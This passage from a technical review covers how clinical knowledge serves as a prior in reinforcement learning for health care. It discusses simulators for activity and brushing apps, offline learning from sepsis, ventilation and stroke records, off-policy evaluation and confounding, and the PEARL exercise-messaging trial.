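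To measure how much there was to gain in the simulator, the team trained a strong reference policy for each simulated person on 5,000 simulated courses. It divided the policy's gain over never sending suggestions by the standard deviation of that person's 36-week total when no suggestions were sent. This ratio averaged 0.479 across the 28 people. The team then made a variant of the simulator with a ratio of 0.275 by strengthening the burden route, and one with a ratio of 0.813 by strengthening the benefit route.

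The team ran 200 simulated trials in each of these three settings. Each trial followed 75 participants, drawn from the 28 models, for 36 weeks. The team compared five versions of the algorithm with sending suggestions at random half the time.

| Version of the algorithm | Total feeling score over 36 weeks |
|---|---|
| Standard, weekly discount factor 0.9 | Indistinguishable from random sending at all three effect sizes |
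| Standard, weekly discount factor 0.5 | Worse than with 0.9 at all three effect sizes |
| Standard plus a separate estimate of each week's long-term value | No better than standard, and slightly worse when effects were weak |
| Standard plus potential-based shaping | Indistinguishable from random sending at all three effect sizes |
| Shaping plus learned reward redistribution | Better than random sending, slightly at 0.275 and 0.479 and clearly at 0.813 |

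The sending probabilities explain most of these results. The standard algorithm's average probability stayed close to 0.5 in the morning and the afternoon, so after 36 weeks the algorithm was still choosing almost at random. With the shorter horizon, the afternoon probability fell to about 0.42 however strong the effects were, so the algorithm was probably not responding to them. Redistribution, which shares the weekly reward among the 12 decisions, raised the morning probability to about 0.53 and lowered the afternoon probability to about 0.47 in the two settings with stronger effects.

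These shifts are small, but the averages obscure some of the learning for individual participants. For one simulated participant, a suggestion raised the expected next activity by 0.047 in the morning and only 0.007 in the afternoon. With redistribution, the probability of a morning suggestion rose to about 0.71 by the end, while the probability of an afternoon suggestion stayed near 0.5. The standard algorithm hardly distinguished between morning and afternoon.

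The tests support using causal knowledge to redistribute a rare reward, but the team tried redistribution only in combination with shaping, so its separate contribution is unknown. The clearest gain also came in a setting where the team had multiplied the effects of suggestions on steps and expectations, two of the measurements that redistribution uses to assign credit.

The tests provide almost no evidence on prior distributions. For these runs, the team reset the prior means for the value of a suggestion to zero and multiplied their variances by ten. The models that estimate the feeling score and redistribute the reward kept their prior means from the earlier trial. No run tested vague priors in these models, so the gain from redistribution may come from the diagram, the earlier trial's estimates or both.

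### Pooling in the Oralytics simulator

After the Oralytics trial, Trella and colleagues fitted a model to each of the 72 participants with usable data. In each simulated session, the model first draws whether the person brushes and, if so, for how many seconds. Both draws depend on the state, the day of the week, the time since joining and whether the algorithm sent a prompt. Simulated participants join on the same dates as the real ones, and the algorithm updates on the same Sundays as in the trial.

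The simulator closely reproduces the trial's overall figures. Simulated participants skipped 47.3% of sessions and real ones 47.7%, and sessions with brushing averaged 131.2 seconds in the simulator and 131.5 in the trial. But a simulator could match all these figures and still simulate the effect of a prompt incorrectly.

The team then ran the whole trial 500 times with full pooling and 500 times with a separate algorithm for each person, leaving the rest of the design unchanged. Pooling gained 0.35 seconds (69.7 against 69.4), about five times the standard error, so the gain is not due to chance variation between simulated trials. But the standard error leaves out the uncertainty in the 72 patient models, each fitted to 140 noisy sessions, which could easily exceed a third of a second.

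Both algorithms started from the same prior distribution, and the one without pooling depends on it for much longer. The small gap could mean that the prior already gave most people a reasonable policy, or that prompts had such small effects that no policy between the limits of 0.2 and 0.8 could gain much. Running both algorithms with a vague prior and with a deliberately wrong one would distinguish these explanations.

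### Insulin dosing

Simulators of blood sugar have a firmer basis than simulators of behaviour because physiologists have measured how the body absorbs food and insulin. The best known, from the Universities of Virginia and Padova, uses equations to model glucose and insulin in virtual people with type 1 diabetes. In 2008 the US Food and Drug Administration accepted it as a substitute for animal tests of insulin-control algorithms.

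Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Basal Glucose Control in Type 1 Diabetes Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used this simulator to train a single policy for the whole virtual population, then adjusted it to each person with a small amount of that person's data. The population policy acts as a clinical prior for each new patient. They compared this approach with standard insulin therapy that included a safety rule to suspend insulin when glucose is low. The share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL was 80.9%, against 77.6% under standard therapy, in ten virtual adults and 65.9%, against 55.5%, in ten virtual adolescents.

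A softer safety limit keeps the learned policy close to doses that appear in the records. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control in People with Type 1 Diabetes*, Emerson, Guy and McConville (2023) tested such methods on 30 virtual patients. Time in the healthy range rose from 61.6% with the strongest earlier method to 65.3%, with no increase in low blood sugar. They also simulated wrong mealtime doses, irregular meals and faulty sensor readings, and one of the methods could correct for all three. This is a useful test of robustness, but to faults in the patients' treatment and data rather than in the algorithm's prior knowledge.

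In a simulator, designers can also remove a safety limit and count the resulting harm, which would be unethical with patients. The count is only as accurate as the simulator's model of physiology, which leaves out much of what disturbs glucose in daily life, such as illness and stress. Zhu and co-workers also trained and tested their population policy in the same simulator, so the prior was guaranteed to come from the population it was tested on.

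### A dementia-care robot

The clearest simulated comparison of reinforcement learning with and without causal guidance uses a robot that talks with people with dementia about their memories. *Causal Reinforcement Learning based Agent-Patient Interaction with Clinical Domain Knowledge* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the simulated patient by their last answer (relevant, irrelevant or missing), their mood (negative, neutral or positive) and whether they are confused, which gives 18 states. The robot can ask an easy, moderate or difficult question, repeat, explain or comfort, and a fixed rule makes it offer a choice if distress or confusion persists. It earns rewards for relevant answers and good mood, and loses 200 points if the conversation ends early.

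The team first let the simulated robot act at random and used a standard program to find a causal diagram from the records. They used the same records to estimate how much each action helps in each state. Explaining raised the expected reward by about 4.3 points when a person in a neutral mood was confused and gave irrelevant answers. Comforting raised it by about 2.3 points when the person was silent, unhappy and confused, but lowered it by more than 6 points when the person was cheerful and not confused. Two nurse practitioners specialising in dementia judged the diagram consistent with their knowledge of care.

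The team then compared four learners over 1,500 rounds of 30 conversations. The first learned by trial and error alone. The second followed only the diagram's advice, apart from 10% random actions. The third weighted the advice and its own experience equally, and the fourth lowered the weight on the advice from 0.7 to 0.2 during training.

The fourth learner did best early in training, but trial and error alone eventually reached similar rewards. The learner that only followed the advice stayed behind. The team also tested the trained robots both with the advice still mixed in and using only what they had learned. With the advice mixed in, the robots had a smaller share of highly rewarded conversations than the robot trained by trial and error alone. The advice helped at the start but did harm if it stayed fixed, much as the theory predicts for a prior that is roughly right.

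The guided learners' early advantage matters more in practice than the eventual tie, because no patient will have 45,000 conversations with a robot. The comparison favours the guided learners, however, because they had extra data before they began. Their advice came from thousands of random steps in the same simulator, including about 3,000 uses each of repeating, explaining and comforting. Nobody tested a wrong diagram. The nurses judged the diagram after the program had found it, so clinical knowledge entered mainly through the simulator.

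### Priors from language models

Some researchers use a language model in place of experts or pilot data because it can answer questions about any number of patients. In *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge*, Alamdari, Cao and Wilson (2024) ask a language model to play many users and say which option each would prefer. They train a contextual bandit on these simulated preferences before it is used. This reduced early regret in two experiments. In one, a language model also played the users in the test, so the source of the prior and the test were closely related. The other is better evidence because it used survey answers from real people.

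If the model reverses a random share *q* of its answers about which of two messages works better, the bandit receives a difference between the messages that is (1 − 2*q*) times the real one. With 30% of the answers reversed, the difference still has the right sign but only 40% of its size. At 50% it is zero, and above 50% it has the wrong sign. Random reversals would therefore slow learning without misdirecting it, as long as they affect fewer than half the answers.

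An error shared by all the invented patients is worse. If the language model simulates older patients as disliking humour when real ones enjoy it, every invented older patient will repeat the mistake, and adding more of them only narrows the prior around the wrong value. The 72 usable Oralytics participants supplied 10,080 decisions in total, so a designer who treated 10,000 invented sessions as real data would give the language model about as much weight as the entire trial. Each invented answer should therefore count for far less than a real one, and the designer has to choose how much less without data.

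A language model can also misjudge the patient's state. Zhao and co-workers had the language model GPT-5 read a patient's state from conversation and then look up the action in a fixed table. It sometimes classed a person who could not elaborate on a topic as confused, when it would have been more accurate to class the answer as irrelevant. For a patient in a neutral mood, the table prescribes an explanation for confusion and an easy question for an irrelevant answer.

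### When the simulator shares the prior's assumptions

In the ADAPT tests, the algorithm and the simulator use the same causal diagram. If a suggestion affects real people's feelings through a path missing from the diagram, the simulated people lack that path too, so ignoring it doesn't hurt the algorithm's test results. The simulator also uses the algorithm's assumption about skipped weekly surveys.

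The simulator also incorporated the scientists' beliefs about the direction of effects. For the effect of many recent suggestions on steps, the team used a prior with mean −0.05 and standard deviation 0.03 on a standardised scale, which gives a 95% probability that the effect is harmful. With at most 12 weeks of data per person, such a prior probably had a noticeable influence on the fitted models. The algorithm's formula for perceived utility is tied even more closely to the simulator, because the team chose its weights to reproduce the hidden utility variable in the simulator's models. The team removed one connection between the algorithm and the simulator by leaving each simulated person's data out of the priors that the algorithm used for that person.

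The Oralytics simulator replaces any negative fitted effect of a prompt on a participant's next brushing with zero, because the scientists considered a harmful prompt nonsensical. A prompt can still worsen later brushing through the record of recent prompts, but the algorithm is never tested on people whom prompts immediately discourage.

Replacing negative estimates with zero also turns noise into apparent benefit. If prompts did nothing for anyone, and each person's estimated effect varied around zero with a standard error of 10.5 seconds (the figure for one complete record), this replacement would leave an average benefit of about 4.2 seconds (10.5/√(2π)). The team's fitting method pulls estimates towards zero, so the real distortion is probably smaller. But it makes prompting look better than it is, and it creates differences between people that a separate algorithm for each person could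 exploit. Full pooling still outperformed separate algorithms.

The earlier experiments on the Oralytics penalty were circular in the same way. Such comparisons can still show that an algorithm is too slow or too complicated to learn from the available data even when its assumptions are right, as the standard ADAPT algorithm was, but they don't test what happens when the assumptions are wrong.

### Tests that would break the circle

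The simplest remedy is to give the simulated patients an effect that contradicts the prior, and to increase the contradiction until the prior does more harm than good. For the weighted average of guess and data described earlier, the break-even point has an exact formula. A prior distribution with mean *m* and standard deviation *τ* reduces the expected squared error, compared with using the data alone, only if

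|true effect − *m*| < √(2*τ*² + *e*²),

where *e* is the standard error of the data. With *τ* at 5 seconds and one person's complete Oralytics record, the break-even point is 12.7 seconds.

| Distance of the true effect from the prior mean | Typical error with the prior | Typical error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 1.9 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
| 5 seconds | 4.5 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
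| 10 seconds | 8.4 seconds | 10.5 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 12.4 seconds | 10.5 seconds |

If a simulator draws its true effects from the designers' own prior, only about one in 90 will lie beyond the break-even point, so the prior will nearly always look helpful. If the designers instead test each distance between the prior and the true effect in turn, they learn how wrong the prior can be before it stops helping. They can then ask the scientists whether an error of that size is plausible.

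Testing the structure of an algorithm requires a simulator whose diagram deliberately differs from the algorithm's own. For ADAPT, one such simulator could include a habit that builds up over two months, which the algorithm's state cannot represent. Another could let people skip the survey because exercise has become unpleasant, so that bad scores are more likely to be missing. A third could remove the burden route, to show what the algorithm loses by allowing for a harm that doesn't exist. If the version with redistribution still did better than random sending in all three, the result would be far more convincing than the present one. For Oralytics, it would be enough to let a prompt shorten brushing for some participants.

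In their digital-twin paper, Gazi and colleagues recommend a milder form of this, in which a team ranks the possible relationships by importance, leaves out those below a cut-off, and builds variants that restore the ones just below it. This guards against omissions that the scientists had considered and judged minor. A diagram drawn by a second group of scientists, without seeing the first, could also expose mistakes that the first group never thought of.

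Data from a real trial would provide an independent check on the simulator. A team can publish the simulator's predictions before the trial starts, including the effect of a suggestion on steps over the next four hours, and compare them with the results. ADAPT will randomise every available decision, so its records will allow that comparison. They cannot directly confirm the simulated advantage of redistribution over random sending, because no group in the trial will receive random suggestions throughout.

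## Studies of hospital records

Simulated patients respond as their designers expect, whereas hospital records describe real patients, often tens of thousands of them, and many are far sicker than participants in app trials. Offline reinforcement learning uses these records to look for a better policy than the one clinicians followed. Most offline methods keep the learned policy close to what clinicians did, so past practice serves as a clinical prior.

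### How past practice becomes the prior

Most offline methods build on Q-learning. Q(*s*, *a*) is the expected total of future rewards for a patient in state *s* who gets action *a* now and the best available actions afterwards. For each recorded decision, the algorithm moves its estimate of Q towards

*r* + γ × max Q(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the recorded reward, *s*′ is the next recorded state, γ is the discount factor and the maximum runs over all actions *a*′.

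Taking the maximum over estimated action values leads to overestimates when the records hold few examples of some actions. Suppose 25 dose combinations are equally good, and their estimated survival rates have independent errors with a standard deviation of about 5 percentage points. The highest of the 25 estimates will be about 10 points too high on average, and the algorithm will prefer that combination because of the error. The update then carries the overestimate into the values of earlier decisions. An offline algorithm cannot correct the estimate by trying the treatment.

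The simplest restriction is to remove actions that clinicians never took. In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025) divided six ventilator settings into ranges, which produced 26,880 combinations, and kept only the 1,870 that appeared in their records. They argue that this also removes dangerous combinations, such as very small breaths with very little oxygen, because clinicians avoid them. The rule is coarse because a combination that appears even once becomes available for every patient. Batch-constrained Q-learning sets a similar limit for each patient state. It trains a second model to predict what clinicians would do, and allows an action only if they choose it often enough for similar patients, for example at least 30% as often as their most common choice.

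Conservative Q-learning keeps every action available but lowers the value of those that clinicians rarely chose. To the usual squared error it adds, for each recorded decision, the penalty

α × [log Σₐ exp Q(*s*, *a*) − Q(*s*, *a*_rec)],

where the sum runs over all actions, *a*_rec is the action the clinician took and α sets the strength. The logarithm is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty is large when another action has a much higher value than the one the clinician chose.

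If the algorithm stores a separate value for each state and action, minimising half the squared error plus this penalty gives

Q(*s*, *a*) = *y*(*s*, *a*) − α × [*q*(*a*)/*p*(*a*) − 1].

Here *y* is the estimate without the penalty, *p*(*a*) is the share of patients in that state who received the action, and *q*(*a*) is the share that would receive it if the algorithm chose in proportion to exp Q. Suppose the survival estimated from the records is 70% with the usual treatment and 80% with an alternative, and α is 0.1. If clinicians gave the alternative to 40% of such patients, the values become 0.72 for the usual treatment and 0.77 for the alternative, and the algorithm recommends the alternative. If they gave it to 5%, the values become 0.73 and 0.17, and the algorithm recommends the usual treatment.

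That caution is sensible if the 80% comes from a handful of patients. But the deduction depends on the share of patients, not on their number, so it is the same for 5% of 100 patients as for 5% of 100,000 unless the designer lowers α. Unlike a prior distribution, a penalty with a constant α keeps its influence as data accumulate, like a fixed constraint.

In *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) vary the penalty with the patient's state. They multiply its weight, α, by a factor that grows exponentially with the network's uncertainty, so the algorithm stays close to clinicians' decisions for unusual patients and has more freedom with familiar ones.

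### Estimating a policy that nobody followed

Researchers cannot watch an offline policy treat patients, so they use off-policy evaluation. Importance sampling gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment resembles what the new policy would have done. Each patient's weight is the product, over all their decisions, of

π(*a* | *s*) / *b*(*a* | *s*),

where π is the new policy's probability of the recorded action and *b* is the clinicians' probability. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights, which makes the estimate more stable.

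If the new policy always recommends one specific action, a patient's weight falls to zero the first time the clinician chooses a different one. If clinicians agree with the policy 90% of the time at each decision, only 15% of patients keep any weight over 18 decisions, or three days at four-hour intervals. Over 120 hourly decisions, about one patient in 310,000 does. Researchers report the effective sample size to show how many patients the estimate effectively uses.

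Fitted Q-evaluation uses all the patients. It fits a new function Q to the records by moving each value towards

*r* + γ × Q(*s*′, π(*s*′)),

which is the Q-learning target with the new policy's own choice in place of the maximum. The average of Q over the patients' first states is the estimated value of the policy. If clinicians rarely did what the policy recommends in state *s*′, the model has to extrapolate, and the records cannot show whether it does so correctly.

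Both methods also assume that the state includes everything that influenced both the clinician's choice and the patient's outcome. When it does not, the estimate is confounded. Suppose half of the patients are severely ill and die 50% of the time, the rest die 10% of the time, and a drug has no effect. Clinicians give it to 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the others. Then 42% of treated patients die, against 18% of untreated ones, and an algorithm without data on severity will wrongly estimate that the drug increases mortality. More records would reduce the statistical uncertainty of this estimate but not correct it. A conservative penalty would not help, because clinicians used both options equally often. Zhao warns that agreement between several evaluation methods does not prove accuracy, because the methods share such assumptions.

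### Sepsis and the vasopressin study

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection. Clinicians treat it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels to raise blood pressure. In 2018, a team led by Matthieu Komorowski published the AI Clinician, which learned from intensive care records to choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. Using weighted importance sampling, the team estimated that more patients would survive under its choices than under the clinicians'. A year later, Omer Gottesman and co-authors published guidelines that listed seven pitfalls in such evaluations, including unsuitable off-policy methods and too little analysis of confounding.

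Luo (2025), in *Dynamic Treatment Regime for Electronic Health Record*, re-examined sepsis policies, comparing results under several reward definitions and evaluation methods, and recommends testing every learned policy against supervised learning and simple rules of thumb. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, applied conservative Q-learning to daily steroid doses.

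*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), published in JAMA by Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025), is the most prominent recent study. Norepinephrine is the first vasopressor for patients in septic shock, and clinicians disagree about when to add a second one, vasopressin. Kalimouttou and colleagues trained an algorithm on 3,608 patients from five California hospitals to decide every hour, for up to 120 hours, whether to start vasopressin, then tested its rule on the records of 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

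The rule recommended vasopressin for 87% of these patients, while clinicians gave it to 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute compared with 0.37 for clinicians. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

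The analysis used four datasets and many sensitivity checks, some of which weakened the result. When the team lowered the hourly discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95, the odds ratio became 0.91, with an interval from 0.79 to 1.11. The association also lost statistical significance when they used two-hour steps or weighted all parts of the reward equally. They calculated an E-value of 1.46, meaning that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole association if it raised both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by 46%. The records did not include the source of infection or when doctors brought it under control, and these factors could plausibly have effects of that size.

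Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that randomised trials of vasopressin and related drugs suggest a much smaller effect on mortality (a risk ratio of 0.95, with an interval from 0.87 to 1.04). They also question the reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death and added 1 for a reduction in the norepinephrine dose, because many small gains can outweigh a death. Discounting makes this worse. With a factor of 0.99 per hour, a death at hour 120 subtracts only about 6 points when valued at the first hour, so six early dose reductions would cancel it. The simple rules that OVISS used for comparison started vasopressin late, for example at a norepinephrine dose above 0.7, and Murray and colleagues would have preferred a threshold of about 0.25.

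Severity is another possible explanation. *When to Press on Vasopressin in Septic Shock Patients* (Rimawi, 2025) reports that patients died more often if they started vasopressin at higher norepinephrine doses or with more lactate in the blood, a sign of severe shock. It concludes that severity mattered more than exact timing. A rule that recommends starting early will tend to match the treatment of patients who received vasopressin before they became very ill. OVISS adjusted for recorded severity, but not for anything doctors noticed at the bedside but did not record.

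A randomised trial called VASSPR will compare starting vasopressin when the total dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 with starting it at 0.4 (*Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic*). It will test whether an earlier start helps on average, but not whether the OVISS rule chooses the right patients.

### Guidelines for mechanical ventilation

Ventilators keep patients with lung failure alive, but high pressures and large breaths can injure the lungs. Guidelines therefore limit both, but according to a study cited by Yu and colleagues, only about 37% to 42% of patients receive lung-protective ventilation. An algorithm that closely imitates the records would also copy these departures from the guidelines. Designers therefore have to decide which of the two conflicting clinical priors to follow, the guidelines or past practice.

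den Hengst et al. gave priority to the guideline on actions, and applied their filter either only after the algorithm had learned its policy or during learning as well. Both versions made the policy safer than unconstrained learning, at a limited cost in estimated reward. Safety here meant the probability of taking an action that the guideline allows, so a strict filter was bound to improve it. The small cost in reward is more informative, because it suggests that the algorithm could find permitted settings with almost the same estimated survival.

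The shaping reward for the patient's condition had no positive effect, possibly because shaping is meant to leave the best policy unchanged. Small differences probably could not be detected anyway, because the effective sample size was low for the learned policies, especially the one that always chose a single action.

In *IntelliLung*, Yousuf and colleagues built clinical knowledge directly into the reward. They asked physicians for safe ranges of seven measurements, such as a blood pH between 7.3 and 7.45, and rewarded each step according to the weighted share of measurements within range. This reward alone would favour keeping a stable patient on the ventilator to collect more points, so they also subtracted 1, the maximum score, at every step and added a reward for days off the ventilator. The safe ranges are still fixed assumptions and carry the same risk as the blood-glucose target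 that harmed patients in intensive care.

Yu and colleagues also tested their policy on 98 simulated patients, built from a model of the heart and lungs and calibrated with data from a German hospital. The policy did better than earlier offline methods. Unlike the records, the simulator can respond to settings that clinicians rarely used, but it has the same limits as the insulin simulators.

### The stroke registry

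*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of confounding and concerns drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke. It used a Korean registry of 129,033 patients from 20 hospitals and analysed the 44,894 admitted after a guideline change in 2018. The algorithm made two decisions per patient, one in the acute phase and one at discharge, and chose among six drug combinations. Clinicians had given the most common combination to 58.9% of patients and the rarest to 1.7%.

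The reward came mainly from the modified Rankin Scale three months after the stroke, which runs from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). Rhee divided the score by 6, reversed its sign, subtracted a further 0.3 for a death and added 0.1 for a score of 0 or 1. One point on the scale, which doctors commonly treat as the smallest difference that matters to patients, corresponds to 0.167 in reward.

In the first comparison, none of the five families of algorithms showed a gain over physicians. Rhee then focused on conservative Q-learning with α = 4, a much heavier penalty than in the worked example above, and varied the reward. The table shows the gain over the physicians' own policy, as estimated by fitted Q-evaluation.

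| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.014 |
| Standard, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.006 to +0.014 |
| Outcome corrected for expected prognosis | +0.0033 | −0.001 to +0.008 |
| Outcome and early worsening both corrected | +0.0025 | −0.002 to +0.007 |

To correct the reward, Rhee trained a model to predict each patient's score from 743 facts known before treatment. The corrected reward used only the difference between the actual and predicted scores, so a severely ill patient who did as badly as expected no longer counted against the treatment. The model explained 70% of the variation in outcomes, which shows how much of the standard reward reflected the patient's condition on arrival.

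With the penalty for early worsening, the gain had a *p*-value of 0.0002 and an E-value of 18.37, which would normally count as strong evidence. Rhee argues that the E-value did not reveal the problem because it concerns unrecorded factors, whereas severity was recorded and influenced the estimate through the reward. Similarly, for one-year outcomes in 35,744 patients, a gain of +0.0133 fell to −0.0004 after correction.

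In principle, the correction should not change the difference between two policies. A patient's prognosis on arrival does not depend on later treatment, so subtracting it shifts the value of every policy equally. The gain probably shrank because the evaluation had not fully separated severity from treatment. The state contained 421 features, fewer than the prognosis model used, and the fitted values were approximations. The two results are also not fully comparable, because the corrected reward left out the extra terms for death and good recovery, and the algorithm learned a new policy for each reward. Rhee estimates that the correction may also have removed up to 27% of a real treatment effect.

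Other results suggest that the apparent gain was noise. When Rhee corrected only the final outcome and kept the penalty for early worsening, the estimate fell to −0.0065. Correcting the penalty too raised it by 0.009, which was not statistically significant. Any real gain was probably too small to measure. Even the largest three-month estimate, +0.0101, equals only about 0.06 points on the Rankin scale, and the upper limit of the fully corrected interval equals about 0.04 points.

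The study also found that the estimated value of a policy depended heavily on the evaluation method. In about 450 training runs, the learning algorithms' estimates of their own policies' values were 5 to 131 times as high as those from fitted Q-evaluation. Importance sampling was not a usable alternative, because its effective sample size was 0.21% of the cohort, or roughly 94 patients.

Stroke prevention may be a poor setting for reinforcement learning. About 98% of the state features were the same at both decisions, so a policy had little to adapt to. More than 80% of patients with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that causes clots, already received the recommended drugs. The result is therefore weak evidence about settings where patients change by the hour and practice varies more.

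### When past practice is a poor guide

Confounding can also make too little treatment look right. Doctors normally raise the vasopressor dose as septic shock worsens, but they withdraw the drug when the patient and family choose comfort care. The records show a falling dose in a very ill patient but not the reason for it. In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) tested whether algorithms learn to copy this pattern. They replaced the lactate values in patient records with progressively higher ones and observed how the recommended treatment changed.

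One model imitated clinicians using each patient's history, including past doses, and reduced treatment by about 15% at moderate to high lactate. A second model left out past doses, gave less weight to common decisions and used conservative Q-learning. It raised treatment by about 10%, as guidelines advise. Yet the first model imitated clinicians more accurately and had the higher estimated value in fitted Q-evaluation (65.3 against 63.4), so a team using these standard measures would have chosen it.

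The link to comfort care is an inference, because the records do not label comfort care. The second model's training also gave 20 times as much extra weight to decisions with an active dose, which may have contributed to its higher doses. Although the audit measures agreement with guidelines, not survival, it found a fault that off-policy evaluation had missed.

Past practice also varies between hospitals. In the OVISS data, clinicians gave vasopressin to almost half of the patients in a Boston hospital but to 20% in a dataset of 208 hospitals across the country. The median norepinephrine dose at which clinicians started vasopressin was 0.6 in Pennsylvania and 0.14 in California, where the algorithm's training records came from. By advising an earlier start, the rule may therefore be partly applying California practice to other places. California practice cannot fully explain the advice,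 though, because clinicians there gave vasopressin to only a quarter of their patients.

Hospital records can reflect outdated treatment. Rhee discarded almost two thirds of a stroke registry because earlier patients were treated under older guidelines. Many studies divide patients at random into training and test groups. Zhao points out that this hides changes in practice because both groups contain the same mixture of years. A policy can therefore perform well on the test group and still recommend treatment that doctors have since abandoned.

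Undertreatment of some groups is harder to detect. In the worked example of the conservative penalty, the alternative treatment raised survival by 10 points, but the algorithm recommended it only where clinicians had used it often. Suppose clinicians had given it to 40% of men and 5% of women, and both groups benefit equally. If the state includes sex, the algorithm will recommend the treatment to men but not to women, because clinicians rarely gave it to women before. Zhao describes how such patterns can reinforce themselves, since a group that receives less treatment also shows less benefit in the data, which then seems to justify giving it less.

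The OVISS team found no significant differences in its rule's recommendations by sex, race or age. That is reassuring about the rule, but this kind of check cannot show whether a group needed more treatment than its records indicate.

### How far a policy can depart from clinicians

Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026), in *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, measured how much can be learned from the records about unusual treatments. They used ICU-Sepsis, a public test environment that other researchers had built from intensive care records, with 713 patient states and 25 dose combinations. Only 2,238 of the 17,825 pairs of state and treatment appeared more than 20 times in the records. The environment uses made-up results for the others, and by default it treats a rare treatment as if it worked like the average of the common ones in that state.

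Alif and colleagues compared this default with the opposite extreme, in which every rare treatment kills the patient. They also calculated the highest survival possible under any assumption about rare treatments. The table gives the estimated percentage survival for five policies.

| Policy | Patients who get a rare treatment at least once | Rare treatments always kill | Rare treatments work like common ones | Highest possible |
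|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy using common treatments only | 0 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 87.5 |
| Batch-constrained learning, common treatments only | 0 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 80.3 |
| Batch-constrained learning, all treatments | 13 | 70.5 | 80.2 | 83.8 |
| Clinicians | 48 | 41.6 | 78.2 | 89.2 |
| Random choice | 99 | 0.8 | 78.0 | 99.7 |

Under the default, choosing doses at random seems as good as the clinicians' care, which is a reason to doubt the default. Alif and colleagues proved that the gap between the two extremes is at most the share of patients who get a rare treatment at least once, multiplied by the difference between the best and worst outcomes. A policy that uses only common treatments therefore has a single value, and the uncertainty can grow with each departure from them.

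Without an assumption about rare treatments, only 6.6% of the comparisons involving them could be settled from the records. No policy was certain to beat the clinicians, because the clinicians' own rare treatments might have been unusually good (89.2% at best, against 87.5% for the best cautious policy). If rare treatments are no better than the average of the common ones, the best cautious policy does beat the clinicians. That assumption is a clinical prior, because it relies on doctors having had good reason to avoid those treatments, and it cannot be tested with the records.

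Even these figures are not adjusted for confounding in the recorded effects of common treatments. Alif and colleagues tested their method on simulated patients whose true responses they knew. When they estimated the effects of common treatments from limited records, about one in ten of the supposedly certain comparisons was wrong.

Agreement with clinicians is an ambiguous measure of quality. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, a 2026 study, reports how often its policy agrees with clinicians alongside its estimates of policy quality and safety. High agreement makes those estimates more trustworthy but leaves less room for improvement. *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, a study of drugs that remove excess fluid, reports the largest estimated benefit in patients for whom the policy differed most from clinicians. The opportunity for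 improvement may well be greatest in these patients, but so is the risk of error. Zhao suggests using the distance from past practice to measure how much of a proposed treatment is untested.

A cautious policy can still improve on clinicians where they disagree with one another. The best cautious policy in the table always chooses the best of several common treatments, and it gains nine points over the default estimate for clinicians. This gain is real only if clinicians chose differently for reasons unrelated to the patient's outlook, such as training or local custom. If they chose differently because one patient looked worse than another, the comparison is confounded again. Rhee tried to separate these two explanations with an instrumental variable, a factor that influences the choice of treatment and affects the outcome only through that choice, but had to set the analysis aside because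 the factor did not meet that condition.

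## Randomised trials with patients and app users

Hospital records mix the effects of a treatment with doctors' reasons for choosing it. A randomised trial avoids this problem by assigning versions of the treatment at random, so that, apart from chance and dropout, the groups differ only in the version they get. A trial can therefore measure the value of clinical knowledge only if the versions differ in whether or how they use that knowledge. Few trials of reinforcement learning make this comparison.

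### The PEARL trial

The PEARL trial compared messages chosen by expert rules with messages chosen by a learning algorithm (Lee, Hegde and colleagues, 2026, *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*). It enrolled 13,463 Fitbit users in the United States between February and June 2024. Participants were aged 22 to 60, reported fewer than 8,000 steps a day, and took part unpaid for 60 days.

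The team based the messages on COM-B, a theory of behaviour change in which behaviour depends on capability, opportunity and motivation. They divided these three factors into six themes: ability, planning, physical opportunity, social opportunity, perceived benefit and prioritisation. Behavioural scientists wrote about 20 messages for each theme, and a language model drafted five to ten more, which experts checked. A message could arrive at 6 am or 3 pm, so the six themes and two times gave 12 possible actions.

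The trial had four arms:

- The control arm received no messages from the study.
- The random arm received one message a day, with the theme and time chosen at random.
- The fixed arm received one message a day, chosen by expert rules from a survey that each person completed on joining.
- The learning arm received one message a day, chosen by a contextual bandit.

The expert rules gave people more messages about whatever seemed to hold them back. The survey scored each theme from 1 to 5, with a low score indicating a barrier, and the system chose themes with probabilities proportional to 5 minus the score. If someone scored 2 on planning and 4 on each of the other five themes, planning would have a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1 each. Three eighths of their messages would then be about planning, compared with one sixth in the random arm. If people preferred a time of day, 70% of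 their messages came at that time. The rules did not change during the 60 days.

For each of the 12 actions, the learning algorithm predicted how a person's steps over the next 24 hours would compare with their usual count. It used recent steps, age, earlier messages and all the survey answers, and the team retrained it every week on the pooled data from the learning arm.

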